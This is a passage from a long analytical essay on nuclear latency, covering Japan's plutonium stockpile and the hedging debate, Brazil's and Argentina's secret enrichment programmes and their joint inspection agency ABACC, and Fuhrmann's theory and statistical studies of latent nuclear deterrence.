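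Japan's plutonium is reactor-grade. Only about two thirds of the domestic stock consists of the fissile isotopes plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, whereas weapons designers prefer more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. Much of the rest is plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and reduce the yield. Reactor-grade material also gives off more heat and radiation. It can be used in a bomb, and the IAEA applies the same 8-kilogram threshold to both grades, but the bomb is harder to build for people who have never made one. Japan also had several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, which the United States and Britain had supplied for research. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Security Deficiency* describes how the Obama administration pressed Japan to send that material to a safer site in America. Japan shipped it in 2016.

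Inspectors would probably notice a diversion. The IAEA concluded in June 2026 that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use, and it found no sign of undeclared activities. But accounting for plutonium in powder and liquid is never exact. In 2025 the reprocessing plants had 3.2 kilograms unaccounted for, which can result from measurement error or from powder sticking to equipment. That is less than half a bomb's worth, but the plants processed nothing that year. At Rokkasho's planned 3.2 tonnes a year, an error of one per cent would be 32 kilograms. The public has also had less information since the government began merging the two reprocessing operators' holdings in its published figures, starting with those for the end of 2022. Matsukubo criticises this change in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*.

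Japan has the plutonium, but there is no public evidence that it has designed a warhead or planned how to deliver one. Although it builds space rockets and is acquiring long-range conventional missiles, it would still need a nuclear device that fits one of them and armed forces trained to handle it.

Published estimates of the time Japan would need differ mainly over these later steps. In 1974, before Tokai opened, American intelligence agencies thought Japan could produce weapons in "a few years". Levite and Dalton now say months. Fuhrmann collected estimates ranging from under six months to about two years. The short ones are believable for a single crude device, if the government ignored its treaty obligations and the engineers already knew roughly what to do. Two years seems more realistic for a tested warhead on a missile. Nishida (2025) points out that building a force that could survive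 an attack and reliably deter China would take far longer than making the bombs.

All of these estimates assume that everyone would carry out a decision to build. Rokkasho gives reason to doubt this, because a regulator and a prefectural government have been able to hold up the central project of Japanese energy policy for years. Samuels and Schoff, who believe Japan is hedging, also expect legal, political and technical restrictions to make a breakout "extremely difficult".

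### A deliberate hedge or a by-product

Samuels and Schoff think that Japan has kept the option on purpose. In their account, Tokyo repeatedly gets the United States to renew its promise of nuclear protection and maintains the foundations of a weapons programme in case the promise fails. They cite Kishi's legal opinion, the 1969 paper and a line of conservative leaders, from Shigeru Yoshida to Yasuhiro Nakasone, who called in private for a Japanese bomb. Shinzo Abe in 2002 and Taro Aso in 2006 said publicly that the constitution permitted nuclear weapons, and Abe's government confirmed this to parliament in 2006. In 2012 parliament added "national security" to the reasons the Basic Law gives for nuclear safety. Samuels and Schoff also find that Tokyo reviewed its nuclear policy, signalled its unease and accepted fresh American reassurance after China's first test, after the end of the Cold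 War and after North Korea's tests. This fits Narang's classification of Japan as an insurance hedger.

Those who reject the hedging explanation see an energy policy that went wrong and became too difficult to abandon. Llewelyn Hughes (2007), in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)*, rejects the term "nuclear hedging" for Japan, though he concedes that the formal barriers to a bomb are surmountable. The energy motive was real in the 1970s, when Japan's ministers pressed it on the Americans at every meeting. Since then, money already spent and promises already made have kept the project going. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) reports that delays at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant add to its cost because the company has to maintain it while it sits idle. Aomori prefecture accepted spent fuel from the whole country on the understanding that the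 plant would reprocess it, and the operator has promised to take steps, including removing the fuel, if reprocessing becomes unworkable. Reactors elsewhere have limited room to take the fuel back, so a government with no interest in weapons could well keep paying for Rokkasho to avoid having to move it.

Most of the facts that the two camps cite fit both accounts. Evidence could distinguish the accounts only where a weapons option and an energy policy call for different choices, and in several such cases Japan has chosen as an energy planner would. A state keeping a weapons option needs hundreds of kilograms of plutonium at home, as pure as possible. Japan left more than three quarters of its plutonium in Europe and gave up the weapons-grade material. Its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is also much larger than a hedge requires.

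The 1980 research institute report is weak evidence of hedging. Japan's own experts doubted the energy case for a second plant, and the government went ahead regardless. That may have been a hedge or just industrial ambition, and the records of the decision would help to show which. If ministers privately defended the plant's budget as a way of keeping the weapons option, Samuels and Schoff are right about more than a few politicians' opinions. Proof of secret work on warhead design would be even stronger evidence of hedging. If Japan gave up Rokkasho once it had somewhere else to put its spent fuel, the sunk-cost account would be much more plausible.

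The evidence so far suggests that both accounts are partly true, for different people and periods. Some officials and politicians clearly valued the option, especially in the 1950s and 1960s. Energy policy and sunk costs explain the size of the stock and why Japan has persisted with the programme since. Utilities and their customers have paid for most of it, so the politicians who wanted the option never had to ask parliament to fund it.

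### The review of the three principles

The principles have been in question since Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. She had long wanted to revise the third, which bars nuclear weapons from Japanese territory, and within weeks of taking office she declined to tell parliament whether a new National Security Strategy would retain the pledge. Her coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called for a "realistic review" of it in June 2026, and from July the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, urged a debate on nuclear policy "without taboo". In October Takaichi told parliament that the government still upheld the principles but there was "room for discussion" about their wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

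A more specific plan emerged on 10 November. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), the government was considering keeping the principles but letting nuclear weapons into Japan during an emergency. It can cite a precedent from the rival Democratic Party, whose foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, said in 2010 that if Japan's security ever depended on a port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide and then answer to the public. For decades, earlier governments had ignored the possibility that visiting American ships and aircraft carried such weapons, so the exception would partly formalize an old practice. Ministers intend to settle the text by the end of 2026.

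Most of the Japanese public opposes loosening the principles. In a poll of June and July 2026, 76 per cent supported upholding them, according to Xinhua's *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026), which cites the Japanese agency Kyodo. A commentary by the Chinese broadcaster, CGTN's *Japan's nuclear moves at odds with public opinion* (2026), adds that 77 per cent in the same poll opposed "nuclear sharing", in which a host country helps to plan for and deliver American weapons. Global Times' *Easing the Three Non-Nuclear Principles would send a dangerous signal* (2026) quotes a co-chair of Nihon Hidankyo, the atomic bomb survivors' organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, calling any dilution "absolutely unacceptable". At a rally in Tokyo on 25 November, the leader of the Social Democratic Party demanded that the government allow no exceptions, and another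 speaker objected that the cabinet meant to change the policy without parliament, according to Xinhua's *Japanese civic group holds rally against Takaichi gov't moves on nuclear policy* (2026). Chinese state media have every reason to play up this opposition, but some members of the governing party also had doubts about a plan to drop the principles from the preamble of the arms-export rules, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), which cites the Asahi newspaper.

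The exception concerns American weapons, so it would not bring a Japanese bomb any closer, and if anything it would tie Japan more tightly to American protection. The proposal to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, which Takaichi promised in October to consider in a "concrete and realistic manner", matters more for latency. Fuelling them would give Japan its first lawful reason to keep some nuclear material outside IAEA safeguards.

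### The terms on which Washington accepted it

The United States has tolerated Japan's capacity to build nuclear weapons for half a century, mainly because of its alliance with Tokyo. In 1974 the CIA and the intelligence staffs of the State Department and the Army judged that Japan was highly unlikely to build weapons unless American guarantees collapsed and a serious new threat appeared. The alliance also discouraged Washington from blocking Japanese reprocessing, a step that Richard Holbrooke, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, warned could "open a fissure in our relationship".

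The consent rights gave the United States leverage over the programme without a ban. Carter used them in 1977 to limit how much fuel the Tokai plant could reprocess. Reagan gave up the chance to bargain over each batch by consenting in advance in 1988. The remaining threat is to end the agreement, which would damage Japan's whole nuclear industry and much else. Since then Washington has relied more on persuasion. Pressure from the United States and China apparently helped lead Japan to promise in July 2018 to reduce its plutonium stock, then about 47 tonnes.

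Japan also accepted inspections and kept its nuclear programme civilian. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976, after the United States had given it more freedom to reprocess, and in 1998 signed the protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Its stated policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific use. That policy is becoming less convincing, because the Atomic Energy Commission projects that the stock will fall to 43.6 tonnes in the financial year 2027 but rise to 45.0 tonnes the year after, as the Rokkasho reprocessing plant starts up. South Korea, which does not have the same US permission to reprocess, asks why it may not do the same.

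These terms hold only as long as Japan's alliance with the United States does. Nishida calculates that a Japanese nuclear force would be worth its enormous cost only if the security treaty between the two countries collapsed. That collapse would also deprive the United States of most of its power to enforce the other terms, just when Japan had the strongest reason to break them.

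## Brazil and Argentina, rivals who kept the technology and gave up the option

Argentina and Brazil never had an American nuclear guarantee. In the 1970s generals ruled both countries, each military had plans for war against the other, and both governments refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both then learned to enrich uranium at secret plants. By the end of the 1990s they had joined the treaty, renounced nuclear explosions of every kind and begun to inspect each other's plants, but they had not given up enrichment.

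Much of the evidence on their motives comes from a three-day meeting in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012, where retired diplomats and nuclear officials from both countries reviewed secret papers from the period with academics. The transcript appears in Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015). The editors warn that participants tended to remember cooperation as smoother than it was, because both governments point to its success when they resist outside inspection. The editors used cables to challenge those memories, but this check is weaker for Brazil because documents on its programme are scarce (Spektor, *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, 2015).

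### Secret enrichment in both countries

Argentina's power reactors run on natural uranium, so it did not need enrichment to generate electricity. It did need enriched uranium for its first nuclear export, a reactor it sold to Peru, and the United States was the supplier. In February 1979 Argentina began building a pilot reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires. In November 1983, a few weeks before the military handed power to the elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, the government announced that it had also enriched uranium at a secret pilot plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia.

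Pilcaniyeu used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through many porous barriers and consumes enormous amounts of electricity. A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy studied the local power supply and concluded that Argentina could not run the compressors for enrichment on any significant scale.

Brazil first tried to buy the technology. In June 1975 it signed a contract with West Germany for eight nuclear power stations and the means to enrich uranium. Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA agreed on safeguards the following February, so inspectors would have had access to what the Germans delivered. The Carter administration then persuaded West Germany to withhold the enrichment and reprocessing technology.

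From 1979 Brazil built small research facilities, some of them secret, in a programme that Brazilians came to call "parallel". The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories, staff and budget. Spektor attributes this to the services' rivalry over money rather than to any grand strategy. Brazil bought small quantities of highly enriched uranium from China and centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe, and it met much of the cost by trading uranium concentrate for Iraqi oil. In September 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil had mastered enrichment. The navy's centrifuges were at Aramar, in the state of São Paulo.

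### What the American cut-offs achieved

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 most affected states outside the treaty. From March 1980, it blocked nuclear exports to countries that refused "full-scope" safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. Brazil and Argentina had accepted inspection only of particular imported plants and fuel. These agreements did not cover the material in either country's home-grown programme (IAEA Bulletin, 1994).

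Argentine officials said Pilcaniyeu was a response to Carter's policies, above all his suspension of the uranium for the Peruvian reactor. This can be only part of the explanation. A shortage of enriched fuel does not explain why Argentina also began a reprocessing plant, and Brazil had ordered enrichment technology from West Germany three years before Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. Both countries already wanted to master the fuel cycle before Washington tried to stop them.

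The cut-offs had more effect on where the work took place. The German technology would have come with inspectors, and when Brazil could not get it, the armed forces went ahead without inspection. American policy probably slowed both programmes, since Brazil needed twelve years from the German contract to its announcement and Argentina got only a pilot plant. But both countries were also running out of money, so it is hard to say how much of the delay American policy caused. Whatever time it gained, the United States lost sight of the most sensitive work in both countries.

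Washington did not apply the pressure consistently either. In August 1983, three months before Argentina revealed Pilcaniyeu, the US Department of Energy let West Germany transfer 143 tons of American-made heavy water to Argentina for its power reactors. Direct bargaining had come closer to a result in November 1977, when Argentina agreed in principle to postpone its reprocessing plant and ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, if Brazil did the same. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, then went to Brazil but failed to get its agreement.

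### Why they wanted the technology and whether they wanted a bomb

Both governments saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way of keeping them on the nuclear periphery while the established powers kept their weapons and export markets. They wanted to be independent of foreign suppliers and expected nuclear skills to spread to other industries. Prestige mattered as well. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, a former Brazilian foreign minister, told the Rio meeting that Brazilian diplomats used to see Argentina as their main competitor for influence in Latin America.

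Historians disagree about how much each country feared the other. One school, which Spektor associates with João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, thinks that each developed the technology in case the other built a bomb. Another thinks that they were rivals who shared a grievance against the United States, and Spektor's archival work mostly supports this view. He found no sign that officials on either side expected the other to get a bomb soon. Brazil's nuclear establishment did redouble its efforts after the Pilcaniyeu announcement, but the people involved describe this as catching up. There was still some unease, and in October 1985 Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice left its course to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

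The evidence that Argentina wanted a bomb is thin. Admiral Carlos Castro Madero, who ran its atomic energy commission, said in 1979 that the country could build one if it chose. After Britain defeated Argentina in the Falklands in 1982, some officers discussed whether nuclear weapons would help win the islands. Mallea and colleagues found no programme that followed from this talk. The best evidence against one comes from a committee that the new president, Alfonsín, set up in 1984 to investigate the commission. It concluded that the military government's nuclear policy had been entirely peaceful, although Alfonsín had strong political reasons to expose the generals.

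Brazil's case is less clear. In September 1985 an army general, Leônidas Gonçalves, and the president of the Senate publicly supported building nuclear weapons. The following August the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the air force had drilled two large shafts for nuclear tests in the Cachimbo hills, in northern Brazil. The government told Argentina that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste and denied their real purpose until 1990. That year President Fernando Collor had them sealed, and his science minister, José Goldemberg, revealed that the armed forces had given Collor a secret 50-page document with plans for a weapons programme.

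Mallea and colleagues play these episodes down, reading the officers' statements mainly as moves in a struggle with Sarney, a weak president who had never won a presidential election. Few people advocated a bomb, and the navy, which won the contest for money and authority, argued against weapons and wanted a nuclear-powered submarine. Roberto Ornstein, who handled international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission, recalled that the shafts looked to him like the initiative of one service or faction.

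This is convincing about Brazil as a whole, but it does not explain the shafts, because a submarine programme does not need a test site. Someone in the air force was preparing for a decision that no government had taken, with no weapons material to test. By Levite and Dalton's definitions, most of the Brazilian state was only latent, while part of its military was hedging. MIT's label of "technical hedger" also fits Argentina, if it means only that a state was unwilling to rule out the bomb. For years both countries insisted on a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which need the same device as a weapon.

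### From a dam to joint inspections

Brazil and Argentina had to settle a dispute over water before they could talk about nuclear matters. Brazil was building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná river, a few kilometres upstream of Argentina, and the dispute lasted from 1967 until an agreement in October 1979. Seven months later General João Figueiredo made the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian president since 1935 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with General Jorge Videla. Both governments were dictatorships, so this first step counts against the common view that democracy ended the nuclear rivalry.

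The idea of mutual inspection came from Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, who proposed in 1977 that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's plants and jointly renounce nuclear explosives. Brazil's foreign ministry immediately rejected the plan, but the Argentines liked it and kept returning to it. American diplomats later came to support it too, once they saw that pressure was not working and the CIA reported that neither country had a weapons programme. The United States eventually helped to train the inspectors and paid some of the cost.

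Each government took care not to surprise the other. Argentina wrote to Figueiredo before it announced enrichment at Pilcaniyeu, and he replied with congratulations. In 1987 Sarney sent a personal envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín about Brazil's success with enrichment before the public heard of it. Alfonsín had proposed bilateral safeguards in March 1985. Sarney turned them down because he depended on the goodwill of the officers who ran much of the programme, but he agreed to a working group when the presidents met at Iguaçu that November. Alfonsín visited the Itaipu dam on the same trip to signal that the old quarrel was over.

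The presidents then began visiting each other's nuclear sites. Sarney went to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, Alfonsín went to Aramar in April 1988, and Sarney saw the Ezeiza reprocessing plant that November. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, had advised against returning the first invitation because he thought it would lead to demands for more openness, which it did. Ricupero thought Brazil's success in enrichment had made the openness easier to accept at home. He told the Rio meeting that "with the game tied, no one was ahead of anyone," which made it easier for the two sides to stop competing at that point.

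Financial concerns also pushed the two countries towards an agreement. Both finance ministries complained that the nuclear programmes were expensive and that the suspicion they aroused discouraged foreign investors. Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor won the presidential elections of 1989 on promises to bring down inflation, and both were more willing than their predecessors to overrule the military. In November 1990 they agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 they signed an agreement at Guadalajara in Mexico that set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agreement's central promise is that neither country will test, use, make or acquire "any nuclear explosive device". This wording covers peaceful explosions, so both countries gave up the option.

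In December 1991 the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which extended international inspection to all nuclear material in both countries. It came into force in March 1994. Both countries brought the Treaty of Tlatelolco into effect that year. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

### How ABACC works

ABACC has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro and a permanent staff of about a dozen officials, half from each country. Four commissioners, two from each country, oversee it, and the governments split a budget of roughly $5 million a year. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. They have regular jobs in the nuclear sector, which they leave temporarily for each mission, so they usually know the type of plant from daily work.

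ABACC audits and measures nuclear material much as the IAEA does, but it owns no laboratory, so samples from one country may go to the other for analysis. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) reports that ABACC carried out 114 inspections in 2020, when it was responsible for 51 sites in Argentina and 26 in Brazil. The IAEA also inspects, often jointly with ABACC, and draws its own conclusions.

Supporters think neighbours make good inspectors. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that Argentines are naturally motivated to make sure Brazil is not building a bomb, and vice versa. This is partly right, but the motive weakens as the two countries grow closer, and their nuclear industries share an interest in keeping outsiders at a distance. The IAEA's presence answers most of this worry, because if the two countries agreed to ignore each other's violations, they would still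 have to hide them from the agency.

### What the two countries kept

Brazil returned to enrichment on an industrial scale soon after it joined the treaty. Its plant at Resende began operating in 2004 under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had attacked the treaty in his election campaign. The plant was subject to IAEA inspection, but Brazil covered the centrifuges so that inspectors couldn't see them, saying they could reveal industrial secrets.

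Inspectors can check an enrichment plant without seeing the machines, by measuring the uranium that goes in and comes out. Seeing the machines helps them estimate how much the plant could produce if its operators decided to make material for weapons. It might also have raised questions about how far the Brazilian design relied on blueprints and parts from Europe. After hard negotiations, the agency settled for an arrangement that kept the centrifuges hidden, though it remained critical of the policy.

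Some Brazilian politicians still talked about the bomb. According to Spektor, Lula's science minister lost his post after saying Brazil should acquire the knowledge to build nuclear devices. Vice-president José Alencar said a nuclear deterrent was valuable for a country with Brazil's borders and offshore oil, and repeated the point after the president's office disowned it. The 1988 constitution restricts nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and Spektor found no reason to think Brazil would abandon its commitments.

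Neither country has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and which Japan signed in 1998. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out any further non-proliferation commitments until the nuclear powers take effective steps to disarm. At the treaty's review conference in May 2026, Brazil (2026) again described the protocol as voluntary. Some Argentines want to sign because it would reassure foreign partners and might induce Brazil to follow, while others fear that ABACC would become redundant and Argentina would lose its only view into Brazil's programme. Refusing has done the two countries little harm. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate limits on nuclear exports, made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it accepted the Quadripartite Agreement as a provisional substitute.

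The nuclear-powered submarine is the most ambitious project Brazil kept, and the slowest. The navy has worked towards one since the late 1970s, and the programme has cost close to 40 billion reais since 2008, according to Army Recognition's *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time*. The first boat, the *Álvaro Alberto*, is now due in 2038, thirteen years late, and the navy says it needs another $194 million a year (Petrov, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, 2026).

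Among members of the treaty, only the five recognised nuclear powers have nuclear submarines. These submarines spend long periods at sea, where inspectors cannot reach their fuel. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement allows for this through "special procedures", which Brazil has been negotiating with the IAEA and ABACC since 2022. Brazil says its submarine will carry conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium, which would have to be enriched further for use in a bomb. That is a real protection, although a country with its own centrifuges could do the enrichment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil’s Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2017) also predicted that if more countries had nuclear submarines, the line between states with nuclear weapons and states without them would blur.

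The old argument about autonomy is still current in Brazil. Lula visited Aramar in August 2026, during a dispute with Washington over its decision to classify Brazil's two largest criminal gangs as terrorist organisations. That decision had raised fears in Brasília of American military intervention. Lula defended enrichment for peaceful purposes and presented the submarine as part of having the strength to say no, according to RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* (2026). He was campaigning for re-election, but previous governments had spent decades on the project.

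### A neighbour in place of a protector

Japan had to satisfy the United States, which protected it, supplied its nuclear fuel and could refuse it permission to reprocess. Washington had no comparable leverage over Argentina and Brazil. It could withhold technology, but after that it had little left to threaten them with. When the Reagan administration backed Britain against Argentina in the Falklands War, Brazilian officials concluded that South American states would have to provide more of their own security.

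Although Brazil and Argentina had no protector, neither had an enemy that a bomb would have helped it face, apart from Argentina's quarrel with Britain over the Falklands, which did not threaten its survival. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) describes regional motives for a weapon as "close to non-existent". Both governments did stand to lose their nuclear industries, through sanctions and suppliers' refusal to sell to them. Each could help the other keep its industry by vouching for it, and other countries took a neighbour's assurance seriously because that neighbour would be the first to suffer from a secret bomb.

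Japan accepted full inspection in the 1970s and accumulated its plutonium under IAEA inspection. Argentina and Brazil instead developed enrichment outside inspection and admitted inspectors once each knew it had caught up with the other. ABACC's planning directors told Dunlap that this would be hard to repeat, because the technical systems had to match and the engineers had learned to trust one another before the presidents did. The political scientist Jacques Hymans regards the inspection regime as more a symptom than a cause of that trust.

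The trust has limits. According to a December 2009 US diplomatic cable released by WikiLeaks, Argentine officials had considered what to do if Brazil left ABACC or developed the capacity for nuclear weapons. They thought this unlikely and did not plan to build a bomb in response. They said Argentina would instead demonstrate its own technology with a peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

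## What latency has gained states and what it has cost

Argentina's potential to build a bomb worried officials in Washington during the Falklands War. On 28 May 1982 National Security Council staff wrote that if Britain humiliated Argentina, an Argentine nuclear weapons capability would be "virtually guaranteed". Latent states hope to raise this kind of concern, but it did not save Argentina from defeat. The Argentine garrison surrendered less than three weeks later, and Argentina never built a bomb.

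Fuhrmann cites the memorandum in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, where he works out when a state without nuclear weapons can use its ability to build them to restrain others. Deterrence means persuading another government not to act by making it expect to fail or to suffer too much harm. A deterrent threat has three requirements. The threatening state must be able to do the harm, there must be some chance that it will, and its target must believe that it can avoid the harm by holding back. People tend to overlook the last requirement, but a government that expects its neighbour to build a bomb regardless has no reason to hold back to prevent it.

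### Threats from a state without a bomb

The mildest threat open to a latent state is what Fuhrmann calls "deterrence by proliferation". The state warns that it will build nuclear weapons if others attack it or cross some other line. The new arsenal is itself the punishment, because it makes the state harder to invade and exposes everyone else to the risk of accidents and unauthorised launches. In 1961 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that Egypt would get atomic weapons "at any costs" if Israel did. The threat did not stop Israel, which probably had its first bomb by 1967, and Egypt never built one.

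Under "deterrence by delayed attack", the state threatens to assemble a bomb after a war has begun and use it on the attacker. The threat can still deter despite the delay, because governments usually consider using nuclear weapons only once a war is going badly. President Nixon, for example, first tried to exploit the American nuclear arsenal in Vietnam in October 1969, about four years after the first US combat troops arrived. Fuhrmann gives the example of Japan, which the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 1999 could have a crude device within a year. A Chinese government planning a long war against Japan would therefore have to allow for a nuclear strike towards the end.

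"Deterrence by doubt" works if other governments suspect that the state already has a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein started a crash programme to produce a crude weapon by the following April. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, wondered whether Iraq might use a nuclear device on his troops as they crossed the desert. Fuhrmann presents this as a case of an unarmed state gaining influence in world politics from its nuclear programme. The generals did worry, but they still launched the ground war in February and freed Kuwait within four days.

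### Why the threats often fail

Each of these threats depends on a weapon that the state does not yet have, so an aggressor has to think several moves ahead to see the danger. It may expect to win before the bomb is ready (Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939), or to stop the work with sanctions, inducements or air strikes. Even if it expects the bomb to arrive, it will care less about distant harm than immediate harm, and the leader who started the war may be out of office by then. Fuhrmann thinks this discounting most weakens the threat to build a bomb, which would have only modest consequences for the aggressor to begin with, whereas a nuclear attack would be horrific even eighteen months later.

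Carrying out the threat would also hurt the state that made it. It would probably face sanctions and strain relations with the countries that protect it, and it would have to pay for the weapons. Fuhrmann cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996, but that paid for a superpower's arsenal and is a poor guide to what a few bombs would cost Japan or Brazil. For most latent states, the political damage would probably outweigh the expense. A state can also carry out this threat only once, since governments rarely give up a bomb after they have built it. South Africa is the only country that has dismantled nuclear weapons of its own making.

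The threat to build a bomb may also provoke a rival to attack before the bomb is ready, or to build one of its own. In 1984 the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads and keep only the means to rebuild them. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz expected that under this arrangement states would rush to rearm in any crisis, in case a rival rearmed first and exploited "its moment of superiority". The strategist Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor". Sir Michael Quinlan, a former official at the British Ministry of Defence, doubted that leaders everywhere would look far enough ahead to be restrained by a weapon nobody had yet built.

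Waltz and Gray were writing about a world in which nobody had a working bomb, so the first state to rebuild one could dominate the others. That part of their argument is weaker today, because nine states have nuclear weapons and Japan would not dominate China or Russia by building one. But a nuclear-armed enemy could now threaten a latent state throughout the months it needed to build its own bomb, a problem that would not have existed in Schell's world. Quinlan's objection applies in either world. The American memorandum of 1982 is some evidence against it, because the officials who wrote it were thinking about a bomb that did not exist, but their country was not at war with Argentina.

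### Known plants, high stakes and visible restraint

Fuhrmann thinks a state can reduce these problems by having enrichment or reprocessing plants that others know about, making the threat only when its vital interests are at stake, and showing that it will not build a bomb unless someone gives it cause.

Enrichment and reprocessing plants shorten the time a state would need to build a bomb. They also show that the state is serious more convincingly than a speech does, because they are expensive and may anger powerful friends. A state that has run such plants for years usually has several sites and many trained engineers, so an attacker could not be sure of destroying the programme. Equipment can also be hidden, as when the Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi buried parts of a centrifuge system under a rose bush in his garden. The threat to build a bomb is believable when the stakes are high, because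 a government might accept sanctions to save itself from conquest but not over a minor quarrel. A state can show restraint by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding work that has no civilian use, which gives rivals less reason to attack or arm themselves.

Fuhrmann sets this out in words, but it amounts to a simple inequality. Suppose that a challenger would gain B by attacking, and that the defender's bomb would cost it C. The delay shrinks that cost by a factor d, which lies between 0 and 1. Let p be the chance that the defender builds the bomb if someone attacks it, and q the chance that it builds one anyway. The threat to build works if

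(p − q) × d × C > B.

Plants raise both d and p, high stakes also raise p, and restraint lowers q. Hardly anyone expects a state to launch a nuclear attack unprovoked, so q is close to zero for a threatened nuclear strike. Fuhrmann therefore considers restraint essential only when a state threatens to build nuclear weapons.

His decision diagram takes these conditions in turn, and Japan can illustrate every branch. The first condition is that the state has known enrichment or reprocessing plants, and Japan has had both for decades. A state with neither fails this condition, because its punishment would come too late and other governments would have had no warning of it.

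The diagram's next branch depends on the stakes. In January 2006 Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace. Japan sent up fighters, but nobody could have believed that it would build a bomb over that, so the theory predicts that latency would not deter another such incident. A threat to build a bomb would be more believable after a missile attack. According to NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk by Fuhrmann, Japan has signalled that it could start producing nuclear weapons shortly after a North Korean missile landed on its soil.

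The last branch is restraint, which Japan has shown by accepting inspections and doing no known work on warheads. Because of this restraint, its threats to build a bomb and to strike later may both work, and a pre-emptive attack is unlikely. But hardly anyone would suspect Japan of hiding a bomb, so it can't deter attackers by keeping them in doubt. If Japan were racing to build a bomb, that suspicion might protect it, but its neighbours would have reason to attack or arm, and a threat to build would be useless because they would expect the bomb anyway.

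Even the good outcomes in the diagram are only "possible success". Fuhrmann expects the political benefits to be small and irregular, and latency will not influence some rivals at all. North Korea, for example, probably knew that its first nuclear test in 2006 would make South Korea want a bomb, but it went ahead because it was more worried about the United States. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the states best placed to use the strategy. All three are also under American protection, so if nobody attacks them, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to their plants.

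### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, tried to measure the effect across the whole nuclear age. They listed 241 enrichment and reprocessing facilities that states built or began to build between 1939 and 2012. Thirty-one countries operated at least one, and ten of them went on to make nuclear weapons. The study counted a state as latent from the year its first plant operated until the year it assembled an arsenal, even if the plant was a laboratory that could not make enough material for one bomb.

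Fuhrmann and Tkach then added latency to an existing statistical model of international conflict. Each observation is a pair of states in one year between 1945 and 2000, one the possible challenger and the other the possible target. The model estimates the probability that the challenger starts a militarised dispute, which can be anything from a threat or show of force to an attack. With other factors held at their average values, a latent target was nearly 40 per cent less likely to face a dispute. The result held when they accounted for whether the target was trying to build a bomb.

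That is a large relative effect on a small risk, since most pairs of countries go for decades without a dispute. Latent states were also an estimated 77 per cent more likely to start disputes, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once Fuhrmann and Tkach controlled for active weapons programmes. They called their evidence preliminary. One reason for caution is that they counted minor incidents like the Russian flight of 2006, which latency should not deter according to Fuhrmann's later theory. If latent states had fewer of those too, the cause was probably something other than fear of a bomb.

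Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also measured latency by enrichment and reprocessing plants, but tested it against a range of military and bargaining outcomes, and found that it "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Iran had agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. From their findings, they predicted that the capacity Iran kept would hurt its economy and security more than it helped them, and that the agreement would not make Iran more influential.

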